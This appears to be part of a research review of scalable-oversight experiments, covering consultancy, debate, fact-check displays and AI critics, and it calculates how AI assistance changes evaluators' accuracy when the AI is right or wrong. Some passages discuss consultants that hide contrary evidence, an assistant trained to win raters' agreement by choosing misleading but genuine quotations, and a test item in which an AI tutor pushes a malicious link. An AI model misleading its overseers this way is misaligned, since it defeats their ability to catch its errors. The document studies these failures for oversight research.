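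If the evaluator can veto the assistant's own output, such as code that runs once a person approves it, the main concern is how many bad outputs get through. Assistance raises this from 4% to 7% of all cases. But unassisted evaluators block four times as many good outputs (18% of cases against 4.5%), so by the earlier calculation they are the better check only if a missed error is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false veto. A second reviewer who examined the disputed cases could reduce the number of false vetoes.

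A procedure can improve overall accuracy while catching fewer of the AI's errors, even when people never see the AI's answer first. Berger and colleagues found that having a second person settle disagreements was about 4.5 points more accurate overall than giving people advice, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The procedure would therefore work well for producing labels but poorly for vetoing the AI's wrong answers.

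Lange offers a middle position, in which people normally defer to a proven AI but stop in four circumstances: the question lies outside the area where the AI has proved reliable, the AI shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the person has evidence the AI probably didn't consider. This is sensible, but people will notice the last circumstance only if they keep examining cases themselves.

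Following a usually correct assistant is reasonable for labelling when the assistant is more accurate on the kind of case at hand, evaluators can't improve on its answers, and its errors aren't especially harmful. But that is also a reason to use the assistant alone, since an evaluator who always defers adds work and no accuracy. When the evaluator has a veto, always following the assistant is a mistake whenever the evaluator's own judgment gives some indication of when the assistant is wrong and missing an error is harmful enough to justify the false alarms. If the evaluator's judgment gives no such indication, working without the assistant won't help either, and the system needs a different kind of check.

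## Experiments in which people judge a model's own answer

In some oversight experiments, people question a model or read its reasoning and then decide whether its answer is right. The model they are judging is also the one helping them, so when its answer is wrong, its help usually supports that wrong answer.

### Chatting with an unreliable model

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues reported an encouraging early result. They had people answer four-option questions with and without an Anthropic language model as a chat assistant. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

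| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result and far higher than they did alone. Most of the experiments described so far found no advantage over the AI alone.

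Only four people took part in each task. Bowman and colleagues dropped a fifth person from each task for scoring too well without help (84% and 89%), because they wanted to study people who know less than the model. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which real overseers could not expect. However, accuracy barely improved between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

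Participants also became too confident. On MMLU their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the model's help. The group's combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

The totals in Bowman and colleagues' study imply that participants correctly answered at least roughly 40% of the questions that the model got wrong when asked directly. This minimum assumes that participants accepted every right answer, because the study did not split accuracy by whether the model was right. Participants credited their methods of questioning the model: they asked for specific facts before asking about the whole question, put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, and restarted the conversation to see whether its answer changed.

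Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and offered a less favourable explanation, that participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In the original data, accuracy was highest when people sent no messages.

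A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole MMLU result. If participants knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest, they would score 57% alone, as they did. Taking the model's answer instead of guessing, with the model right on 57% of those questions, would raise their score to 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%. That is almost exactly what they scored with the model, and it requires no skill at spotting errors. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know and that the model is equally accurate on the questions they don't know.

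The message counts are weaker evidence. Hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so questioning the model could be useful even if it is associated with lower accuracy.

The explanation fits QuALITY less well. The same calculation gives 72%, below the 76.8% that participants achieved, and Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy on QuALITY. Participants could check the model's claims by asking it for a quotation and searching the story for it, which they could not do on MMLU.

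If people answer only the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest, their advantage over the model equals the share of answers they know multiplied by the model's error rate, so it shrinks as the model improves. For people who know 43% of the answers, the advantage is 18 percentage points when the model is wrong on 43% of questions but only four when it is wrong on 10%. It is smaller still if the better model's remaining errors are mostly on questions people can't answer either.

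### A model that is right three times out of four

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment, their Study 1, on questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The 192 participants, recruited online, each answered four two-option questions, one on each of contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they stated how likely they thought each answer was, chatted with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 for a median of about seven minutes, and then gave a final probability. The instructions explained the questioning methods that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants.

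The researchers had already asked the model every question directly, and they call its answers the model's guesses. They chose each participant's four questions so that the model's guess was right on exactly three. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% afterwards, but the model alone scored 75%. Participants were less convinced by the model's wrong guesses than by its right ones. The average shift would have taken an initially undecided participant to 69% confidence in a wrong guess and 82% in a right one.

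Participants chose the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the model's guess was wrong. Tossing a coin would have given about 96. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 40 of them, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from several lines of questioning, or both. In 20 others, the model argued for the right answer during the chat. The remaining 12 included slips, one person who already knew the answer, and six who learned nothing useful.

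| | Model's guess right (576 answers) | Model's guess wrong (192 answers) | All 768 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 55% (assumed) | 55% (assumed) | 55% |
| After the chat | 82% | 37.5% | 71% |
| Model's guess | 100% | 0% | 75% |

Recchia and colleagues did not calculate break-even rates, but we can estimate them from these figures. The 82% follows from the other two results, since 0.75 × 82 + 0.25 × 37.5 is about 71. If people started out equally accurate on the questions the model got right and those it got wrong, their accuracy rose by about 27 points when the model was right and fell by about 17.5 when it was wrong. That puts the lower break-even rate at about 32% and the upper one at about 61%. The model was wrong on 25% of questions, which is below the lower rate and consistent with the finding that it did better alone.

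The 55% assumption affects only the upper rate, and it may be slightly off. Recchia and colleagues estimate that participants initially gave the correct answer a probability of 52% and the model's guess 53%. If participants had been equally good on the questions the model got right and those it got wrong, the second figure should have been lower, because believing a wrong guess means doubting the correct answer. They were therefore probably a little worse on the questions the model got wrong. If their first answers were right on 50% of those questions and 57% of the others, the upper rate would be about 67% instead of 61%. The two probabilities are only weak evidence of a difference, because they are rounded and come from different statistical models. Splitting the first answers by whether the model's guess was right would show whether the difference is real.

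People who are barely better than chance on a two-option question disagree with about half of the model's answers, so they catch about half of its errors, mostly by luck. The 17.5 points they lost by talking to the model were therefore mostly lucky catches.

Participants' disagreements with the model became more informative after the chat. They rejected about 100 of its 576 right guesses and 72 of its 192 wrong ones, so the model was wrong in about 42% of the cases where they disagreed with it. Before the chat, the figure would have been about 29%, on the same assumption that participants were 55% accurate whether the model was right or wrong. The assisted judgments were better for flagging answers for a second look, even though they flagged fewer of the errors.

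Recchia and colleagues also tried to reproduce the participants' skill by having the model imitate each person's questioning on 72 new questions, on which it normally scored 75%. They offered a reward for any strategy that raised its accuracy by at least ten points. The most successful strategy, from a participant who held unusually long conversations, fell just short, raising accuracy to 84.9%. The researchers think the long exchanges helped mainly by giving the model more chances to reconsider. Such chances wouldn't help if the model's mistaken beliefs were consistent or if it was deliberately hiding an error.

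### Reading arguments for both answers

Before the chat, half of the participants in Study 1 read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. The instructions pointed out that at least one of the arguments had to be flawed. Recchia and colleagues hoped that considering the opposite answer would reduce confirmation bias.

On the questions that the model got wrong, the participants who read both arguments were more accurate than those who only chatted (p < 0.001). Overall, they scored 73% against 69%, and the difference was not significant. The two results are compatible because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. Even a 20-point improvement on those would raise overall accuracy by just five points, which could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size.

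Reading both arguments made people more cautious about the model in general. Someone who started out undecided would have ended up 74% confident in its guess on average, compared with 83% for those who only chatted. The researchers found no clear sign that this caution was greater when the guess was wrong. They also found no matching fall in accuracy when the guess was right, although they could have missed a small one. The result for wrong guesses came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers hadn't committed to in advance, so it needs repeating.

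The arguments made people's judgments worse by another measure, the Brier score, which penalises both confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones. Those who only chatted had a better average score because they deferred more confidently to a model that was right three times out of four. Like overall accuracy, the Brier score can favour deference even when the goal is to catch errors.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) calls a similar arrangement *double consultancy*. The judge sees a case for each answer, but neither side sees or replies to the other's. Comparing it with debate shows how much the replies contribute. Study 1 had no replies, so any benefit must have come from seeing the other side's case.

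*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested the effect of showing people the model's two most likely answers on the 122 low-confidence items mentioned earlier. Where the model was right, this raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points over the unassisted baseline. Where it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, an increase that could be due to chance. Since all these items were low-confidence, the result may not hold for mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

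### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in Study 1 had no source of information except the model. For Study 2, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK and gave them time and web access. Over several weeks, each person worked through 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation, and was paid $17.50 per question. They gave a probability, read an answer with reasoning from OpenAI's gpt-4-0613, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, before making their final judgment. The model answered 36 questions correctly and 12 incorrectly.

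Half of the participants also received about six research questions that the same model had written to help them check its answer. One test question was a choice between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The model suggested looking up the two words that differed, which mean "cry" and "scream".

The suggestions didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without them. People would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer. The two groups also did about equally well on the 12 questions the model got wrong. Experts who reviewed those questions judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

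Among the first 67 participants, those with the suggestions did slightly worse (72% against 74%). Among the remaining 39, who could earn a $15 bonus for each right answer, accuracy did not differ significantly with and without the suggestions. The bonus may have encouraged more careful research, but the instructions changed at the same time and the second group was small.

More worryingly, participants became more confident in a wrong answer after reading it, and their average confidence rose further after they researched it online. If people weigh evidence correctly, research should on average make them less confident in wrong answers. Individual searches can mislead, though, and chance may have contributed because there were only 12 wrong answers.

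Participants' notes help explain why. Many treated the lack of contrary evidence as support for the model. One, who had struggled with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Finding nothing against an answer is good evidence for it only if the search would probably have turned up any problem that existed. A 20-minute search on a specialised question often wouldn't have. Recchia and colleagues call this reasoning confirmation bias, but participants may also have overestimated how thorough their searches were.

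Another ten people answered the same questions with web search and no AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as the people who had seen the model's answers. They were not a proper control group, because Recchia and colleagues recruited them separately and did not assign people to the group at random. With so few people, the group's average could easily be eight points too high or too low. Recchia and colleagues also did not report the group's accuracy separately for the questions the model got right and wrong. Seeing the model's answers may have made little difference to people's judgments, or it may have raised accuracy on 36 questions and lowered it on the other 12 by enough to cancel the gain.

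The spread of scores suggests that it made a difference. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 points in this group but 4 points among those who saw the model's answers without the suggestions. If people of equal ability independently answered 48 equally hard questions, the standard deviation of their scores would usually be about 6 points. A spread of 4 points suggests that people were getting the same questions right and wrong, partly because some questions were harder for everyone, but probably also because they were following the same model. A shared assistant can raise the scores of weak evaluators and lower those of strong ones without changing the average.

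### Consultants that argue for an assigned answer

People also had trouble finding missing evidence in an earlier experiment on consultancy, in which a single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about short stories that the consultant could read but the judge could not. They assigned the consultant one of two answers, which was correct half the time. The consultant could support its answer with quotations that software had checked against the story.

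People judging these arguments were right 78% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Half of the consultants were wrong, so even if people were always right when the consultant was right, they must have been right 56% of the time when it was wrong to average 78%. Wrong consultants therefore lowered accuracy by at most about four points from the 60% baseline, and may not have lowered it at all. The comparison is approximate because the baseline used different questions.

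People still made more mistakes when the consultant argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one. Khan and colleagues examined every mistaken judgment and found that in 74% of those from consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. The judge could ask for contrary quotations, but if none appeared, the judge could not easily tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding them. In 14% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge had accepted the wrong answer even though the consultant offered no plausible evidence.

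Hearing a single expert consultant argue for one answer doesn't always make judges more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges' accuracy was 51.25% before the argument and 48.75% afterwards, a difference well within chance.

Khan and colleagues also tested what happens as consultants become more persuasive. They had a model write up to 32 versions of each argument and used another model to pick the one most likely to convince the judge. This helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones, so the judge's accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that the models had already learned to argue well for right answers during training and had more room to improve at defending wrong ones. In debates between two AIs, by contrast, greater persuasiveness raised the judge's accuracy.

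The judge in these tests was GPT-4-Turbo, not a person. In a smaller experiment with human judges, weaker consultants produced a smaller gap between the judges' accuracy when the consultant argued for the right answer and when it argued for the wrong one. This fits the same pattern but doesn't show that stronger consultants lower people's overall accuracy.

### Why the consultant's error rate matters

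The fall in accuracy also depends on the consultant being wrong half the time. Suppose a more persuasive consultant raises accuracy by 6 points when it is right and lowers it by 12 points when it is wrong. If it is wrong half the time, overall accuracy falls by 3 points. If it is wrong a quarter of the time, overall accuracy rises by 1.5 points, even though accuracy on the wrong answers falls just as much. If the consultant is so persuasive that the judge always agrees with it, overall accuracy is 50% at the first error rate and 75% at the second.

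The error rate also determines whether a judge appears to improve on the consultant. The table applies the conditional accuracies from Study 1 (82% when the model was right and 37.5% when it was wrong) to both error rates.

| | Consultant wrong half the time | Consultant wrong a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who always agrees | 50% | 75% |
| Judge with Study 1's conditional accuracies | 60% | 71% |

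The same judge scores ten points higher than automatic agreement in one experiment and four points lower in the other. In practice, people who knew that a consultant was wrong half the time would probably trust it less.

Assigning sides at random is a good test of whether judges can distinguish sound arguments from unsound ones. A judge who always agrees with the model does no better than chance, and the model argues for the wrong answer in half the cases, which makes it easier to measure judges' accuracy on those cases. Random assignment also roughly tests how judges would cope with a model that often tried to mislead them. But it can't show whether a person improves on a model that usually gives its best answer. Testing that requires open consultancy, in which the model chooses its own side and is wrong as often as it normally would be. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary consultancy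 is probably a weak baseline for debate to beat, because the consultant is wrong half the time.

A model's mistakes may also be harder to spot in open consultancy, because the model argues for answers it chose itself. A consultant with an assigned side often has to defend an answer it would have rejected, and Khan and colleagues found that models arguing for the wrong answer often conceded. When Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy with AI judges, the judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or the wrong answer. People in Study 1 did somewhat better, accepting about 82% of the model's right guesses and 62.5% of its wrong ones.

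Recchia and colleagues argue that tests of oversight methods should consider using open consultancy as a baseline. When they published, they knew of no public test in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than those with a leading model as open consultant. Neither of their methods had a significant overall advantage over open consultancy, even though the researchers skipped the step in Roger's original proposal that trains the consultant to convince the evaluator.

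## How the form of assistance changes gains and losses

The assistants in those experiments mostly argued for an answer. An assistant can also provide less, such as only the sources it found. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what difference this makes by keeping the task and the assistant the same and changing only what raters could see.

The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot for real users was factually accurate. The reference answer was the majority view of three trained fact-checkers. The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web, pick out quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence. They took the most common verdict as its final one, and the share of usable runs that agreed as its confidence.

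The assistant was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Unaided raters, recruited online and not selected for fact-checking skill, were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5% of them, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right on about 71%. Sending those 280 sentences to people and accepting the assistant's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

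Jain and colleagues then asked whether the assistant could help people with the sentences that were hardest for it. They divided a pool of raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and each of the other nine saw a different selection of the assistant's output.

### One fact-check shown in different ways

The table covers six of the ten groups and only the 280 low-confidence sentences. "Right" and "wrong" describe the assistant's final verdict, even where raters never saw it. Figures marked "about" are estimates from the paper's overall accuracies and regression results.

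| What raters saw | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Accuracy, all 280 | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | | |
| Search results | about 71% | about 64% | 68.7% | about 0 | about −3 |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 8 | −2.5 |
| Verdict and confidence | about 78% | about 53% | about 68% | about 7 | about 9 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | about 15 | about 17 |
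| Two opposing fact-checks | about 69% | about 59% | 64.9% | about −2 | about 3 |

A chart caption gives the unaided average as 69.3%, which is probably a mistake. The weighted average of the two groups of sentences is 67.4% (0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5), and the paper's appendix gives 67.3%. Using the caption's figure would shrink the apparent benefit of evidence from six points to four, and would make the display with reasoning and verdicts look almost useless on average.

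The display with the reasoning and verdicts had both the largest gain and the largest loss. The assistant was wrong on about 111 of the 280 sentences. At these rates, an unaided rater would catch about 68 of those errors, a rater with the evidence about 71, and a rater with the reasoning and verdicts about 50. Overall accuracy was still 2.5 points higher with the reasoning and verdicts than without help, but this difference could be due to chance.

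Quoted evidence was the only display that clearly helped when the AI was right and showed no sign of harm when it was wrong. This finding is moderately well supported. The eight-point gain when the AI was right is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), but the overall improvement (p = 0.023) was one of nine comparisons and wouldn't be significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. The data also don't rule out a loss of up to about six points when the AI was wrong.

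It is also unclear how often the evidence itself was misleading. The quotations came from a run that had reached the AI's final verdict, so on the 111 sentences the AI got wrong, raters saw material from which it had drawn the wrong conclusion. Jain and colleagues point out that the material may still have been accurate and useful, and that the AI may have gone wrong later, in its reasoning. Raters who saw only the evidence were right on 64% of these sentences, so they often drew a better conclusion than the AI had. This doesn't show whether they would notice misleading quotations. To find out, researchers would have to sort the sentences by whether the evidence pointed to the right answer.

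### Why routing changes which display is best

The assistant was wrong on 12% of all sentences but on 40% of those sent to people. This difference reverses the ranking of the displays. The next table applies the conditional accuracies above to both error rates.

| | AI wrong on 12% | AI wrong on 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided raters | 70% | 67% |
| Raters with evidence | 77% | 73% |
| Raters with evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 81% | 70% |
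| AI alone | 88% | 60% |

At the lower error rate, evaluators are over three points more accurate when they see the verdicts than when they see only the evidence, but at the higher rate they are less accurate by about the same amount. Accuracy is equal with the two displays when the AI is wrong on about 26% of sentences. A developer who tested both on a representative sample would therefore choose the display with verdicts, and would then use it even on the sentences where evidence alone works better.

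The 12% column is only a calculation, and real raters would probably do somewhat better, since sentences the AI is confident about tend to be easier for people too. But Jain and colleagues found that some other displays beat evidence when the AI was more confident, as the calculation predicts.

Routing also limits how many errors any display can help people catch. The assistant made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on the 1,638 sentences that no person reviewed. The most accurate combination in the study, which used majority votes from raters with evidence, was right on 91.3% of all sentences. Roughly three quarters of its 167 or so mistakes were confident AI errors on unreviewed sentences, which a better display could not have prevented.

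Routing helps more when the AI's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It did so fairly well in the fact-checking study, although the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* used separate data to choose thresholds and found a much smaller benefit. On 952 test items, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time alone and 69.3% with the best routing rule. Perfect routing would have added 8.9 points, the share of items on which the AI was wrong and most people were right. The AI's confidence was too similar on right and wrong answers to identify those items, and on deception tasks it gave no indication of which answers were right.

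### Pay and practice

A bonus for accuracy didn't help raters resist the AI's bad verdicts. Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions, offering raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right on at least 80% of their sentences. The bonus seemed to help unaided raters, whose accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61% to 67% (p = 0.049). But the regression results imply that raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were right on only about 40% of those sentences, so the loss from assistance grew from about 17 points to about 27. The assisted groups took part a week after the unaided one, which makes the exact size of the loss less certain.

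Practice changed the results more. In a later round, the researchers drew on the same pool of people, many of whom had by then done a lot of fact-checking. Unaided accuracy on the 280 hard sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Showing evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy, and showing everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered it to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

Rater skill explains part of this change, since better evaluators have less to gain and more to lose. In the earlier round, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts made about half as many mistakes where the AI was right, and gave about a quarter fewer right answers where it was wrong. If practised raters responded in the same proportions but started out about seven points more accurate on both kinds of sentence, the gain would shrink from 15 points to 11 and the loss would grow from 17 points to 18. If the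 AI were wrong on 40% of sentences, overall accuracy would then fall by about half a point instead of rising by 2.5 points.

Jain and colleagues measured a fall of four points, so something else probably contributed. The display they tested also showed the AI's confidence, which the calculation leaves out. They report these later results only for all 280 sentences together, so it isn't clear whether practised raters gained less from correct verdicts, lost more to incorrect ones, or both.

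Practice may also explain much of the gain in the study's best overall result. Routing with evidence-assisted raters reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing with unaided raters, a highly significant difference. But the unaided ratings came from the first round, while the assisted ones came from a later round open to people who had already taken part. When the researchers later tested both at the same time, routing reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with evidence-assisted raters.

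### Two suggested answers

Showing more than one candidate answer also avoids pushing a single verdict. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, mentioned in the previous section, tested this by showing people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to 122 low-confidence items, with a short explanation for each answer.

| 122 low-confidence items | AI right (46 items) | AI wrong (76 items) | All items |
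|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |

People given two suggestions were almost ten points more accurate than people without help, and about as accurate as the AI. The researchers interpret this as overreliance because the improvement was statistically significant only on items the AI got right.

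An assistant that helps only when it is right has a gain and no loss, which Jain and colleagues describe as the ideal. After seeing the AI's suggestions, participants here were, if anything, slightly more accurate on the items it got wrong. The confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.2 points to a rise of 12.7, so a large loss is unlikely. However, the interval is probably too narrow, because it appears to treat several people's answers to the same item as independent.

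The researchers also argue that when the AI was wrong, people adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. Those who did were right in 22.0% of cases, compared with 28.9% for those who didn't. (They could still be right, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct.) But unassisted people got only 19.3% of these items right, so even those who adopted a suggestion did no worse than people who had never seen one.

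There could still be a loss on the items where both suggestions were wrong. Among all 191 low-confidence items, including those the researchers set aside for choosing thresholds, there were 15 such items that most unassisted people got right and most assisted people got wrong. Most assisted people were right on another 18 items with two wrong suggestions. The net effect of assistance on these 33 items could be anywhere from 15 fewer correct majorities, if most unassisted people were also right on all 18, to three more, if most were wrong on all 18. A second suggestion that is sometimes correct could raise overall accuracy enough to hide such a loss.

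A larger study does suggest that showing several candidate answers can reduce accuracy. Shi and colleagues' raters, who chose among up to three answers from Sonnet, did 16 points worse than unassisted raters on the items Sonnet got wrong. Their study covered items at every level of confidence, and an AI that is confidently wrong is less likely to have the right answer as its second choice. The unassisted committees were also right on 37% of Sonnet's errors, so accuracy had further to fall. Both studies recruited different people for each condition, so differences between the groups may also have affected the results.

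The subtask design avoided a loss but produced no benefit. GPT-5-mini divided each item into smaller questions, proposed answers, asked people for help with those it was unsure about, and then wrote the final answer itself. Its final answers were always wrong on the 17 items about deception, whereas unassisted people were right about half the time. In one of these conversations, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini wrote ten questions about gardening and did not ask whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. People cannot catch an error if the assistant leaves out the relevant question. On the other items, accuracy was about 31% with subtasks and 25% without help.

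### Debate between two AIs

Debate is the best-known way to show people more than one side. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), three experiments with human and AI judges found that judges are more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. That error rate makes consultancy look bad, as the previous section explained.

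In 2024 Kenton and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using AI judges. They ran debates and consultancies with assigned sides, then kept only the consultancies in which Gemini 1.5 Pro defended the answer it would have chosen. In the debates, they treated the debater defending that answer as the lead. The lead's answer was right on 88% of questions about a text the judge couldn't read, 84% of questions without a text and 71% of questions with images.

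Judges did much better with debate than with consultancy when the model's own answer was wrong, and slightly worse when it was right. A judge who wants the highest overall accuracy might still prefer consultancy. On the questions about a hidden text, overall accuracy was higher with consultancy because the model was right about seven times as often as it was wrong. To come out ahead, debate had to add more than seven points of accuracy on the model's wrong answers for each point it lost on the right ones, and it didn't.

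Those results compare one kind of assistance with another, so they don't measure gains or losses relative to judges working alone. They also may not apply to people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate improved people's accuracy, but that some AI judges improved and others got worse.

The debate display that Jain and colleagues tested was less successful with people. Raters saw two full fact-checks side by side, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Adding the opposing fact-check nearly removed the large loss that a single full fact-check had caused, but it also removed the gain. Overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of unaided raters. The researchers suggest that people may have stopped reading, since the display had twice as much text as any other. They also hadn't trained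 the model to argue both sides, and neither fact-check replied to the other. The opposing arguments in Recchia and colleagues' first study had no replies either, but they seemed to help people on questions the model got wrong.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* tested three-round debates in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. People chose between two statements about a scientific or technical subject, read a debate about them and chose again. In the main experiment, the accuracy of 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen of them corrected a wrong answer, and four switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

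This was the largest of three improvements after the same kind of debate. In the other two experiments, people read a debate and answered again before discussing it in a group, and accuracy rose by 11 points among 127 people and by 4 points among 105. Across all three, accuracy rose by about ten points, as 58 people corrected a wrong answer and 25 gave up a right one. No group answered twice without reading a debate, so some of the change may have come from people reconsidering their answers.

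The study divides people by what they believed beforehand about the general subject, for example whether supersonic aircraft had ever existed.

| Belief about the subject | People | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Mistaken | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Neither group's improvement was statistically significant on its own. This split shows whether debate can correct people's own misconceptions, but not whether it helps them catch an AI's mistakes, because every debate had one side that was right and one that was wrong. To calculate a gain and a loss, researchers would have to record which answer the AI would have given by itself, as Kenton and colleagues did.

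The consultancy results in the same study could be split that way, since each consultant defended either the right answer or the wrong one, but the study reports only the total. Total accuracy barely moved even though 34 of the 80 people changed their answers, because 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. If half of the people heard a consultant defending the wrong answer, and everyone who switched did so to agree with the consultant, the gain was 40 points and the loss 45. An assistant with that gain and loss would raise accuracy by more than 30 points if it were wrong only 10% of the time.

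### What the displays without a clear loss have in common

With every display that avoided a clear loss, raters had to work out an answer from sources, choose between candidates or decide which of two arguments was better, rather than accept or reject a single conclusion. This may help because people can't save effort by agreeing.

The fact-checking study best supports this explanation, because the loss grew as raters saw more of the AI's own judgment. There was no measurable loss with sources alone. The regression results imply losses of about 4 to 8 points with a verdict alone or with reasoning but no verdict, though each could be due to chance. The loss was about 9 points with a verdict and confidence, and about 17 with evidence, reasoning and verdicts. Raters also spent much longer on each sentence when they saw evidence than when working unaided, so the extra time may have helped as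 much as the absence of a verdict.

Support from the other designs is weaker. Search results alone, opposing fact-checks and subtasks showed neither a clear gain nor a clear loss, and people may have largely ignored the first two. The pair of suggested answers showed a gain, but on items where people had few right answers to lose, and Shi and colleagues found a substantial loss with a similar design. Only quoted evidence showed a clear gain with no apparent loss. That result came from one round of one study, and the benefit had mostly disappeared once raters were more practised.

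The fact-checking assistant had also learned from people's demonstrations of careful research. An assistant rewarded in training for winning raters' agreement could choose genuine quotations that pointed to the wrong answer, and hiding its verdict would then offer little protection.

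## Identifying assistant errors and collecting enough of them

Sorting cases by whether the assistant was right is simple when the assistant gives a verdict. But a critique, a set of quotations or a conversation can be right in some respects and wrong in others. The size of the loss then depends on what researchers count as an error.

### What counts as an error

Suppose an AI critic lists the serious problems it finds in each of 200 programs, and an evaluator then accepts or rejects each program. Half of the programs contain one serious bug.

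| Program and critique | Programs | Right without the critic | Right with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy, critic named the real bug | 70 | 50% | 90% |
| Buggy, critic named only an imaginary problem | 20 | 50% | 70% |
| Buggy, critic named nothing | 10 | 50% | 20% |
| Sound, critic named nothing | 60 | 80% | 95% |
| Sound, critic named an imaginary problem | 40 | 80% | 50% |

The critic raises overall accuracy from 65% to 78%. Its error rate and the loss depend on the definition of an error.

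| The critic counts as wrong if it | Error rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| implied the wrong verdict on the program | 25% | 30 points |
| missed the real bug | 15% | −3 points |
| named an imaginary problem | 30% | 13 points |
| did either of the last two | 35% | 16 points |

Much of the disagreement comes from the 20 buggy programs for which the critic named only an imaginary problem. The critic's implied verdict that the program is bad is correct, but its reason is wrong. Evaluators reject more of these programs with the critic's help, so counting them as assistant errors makes the loss look smaller. A rejection for the wrong reason is still correct if it serves only as a training label, but if a programmer then fixes the problem the critic named, the real bug stays in the code. Researchers can avoid choosing one definition by reporting every row and asking evaluators which flaw led them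 to reject the program.

Bad reasons for a correct verdict are especially hard to spot. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of worked solutions in which the errors are known. One test uses 294 arguments that correctly conclude that a program doesn't work but misidentify what is wrong with it. The best AI model found the flaw in 40% of these arguments, and human experts found it in 26%. On a wider set of flawed arguments about programs, the figures were 77% and 60%. The experts often disagreed with one another about the 294 arguments, so some of the arguments may not have a single clear flaw.

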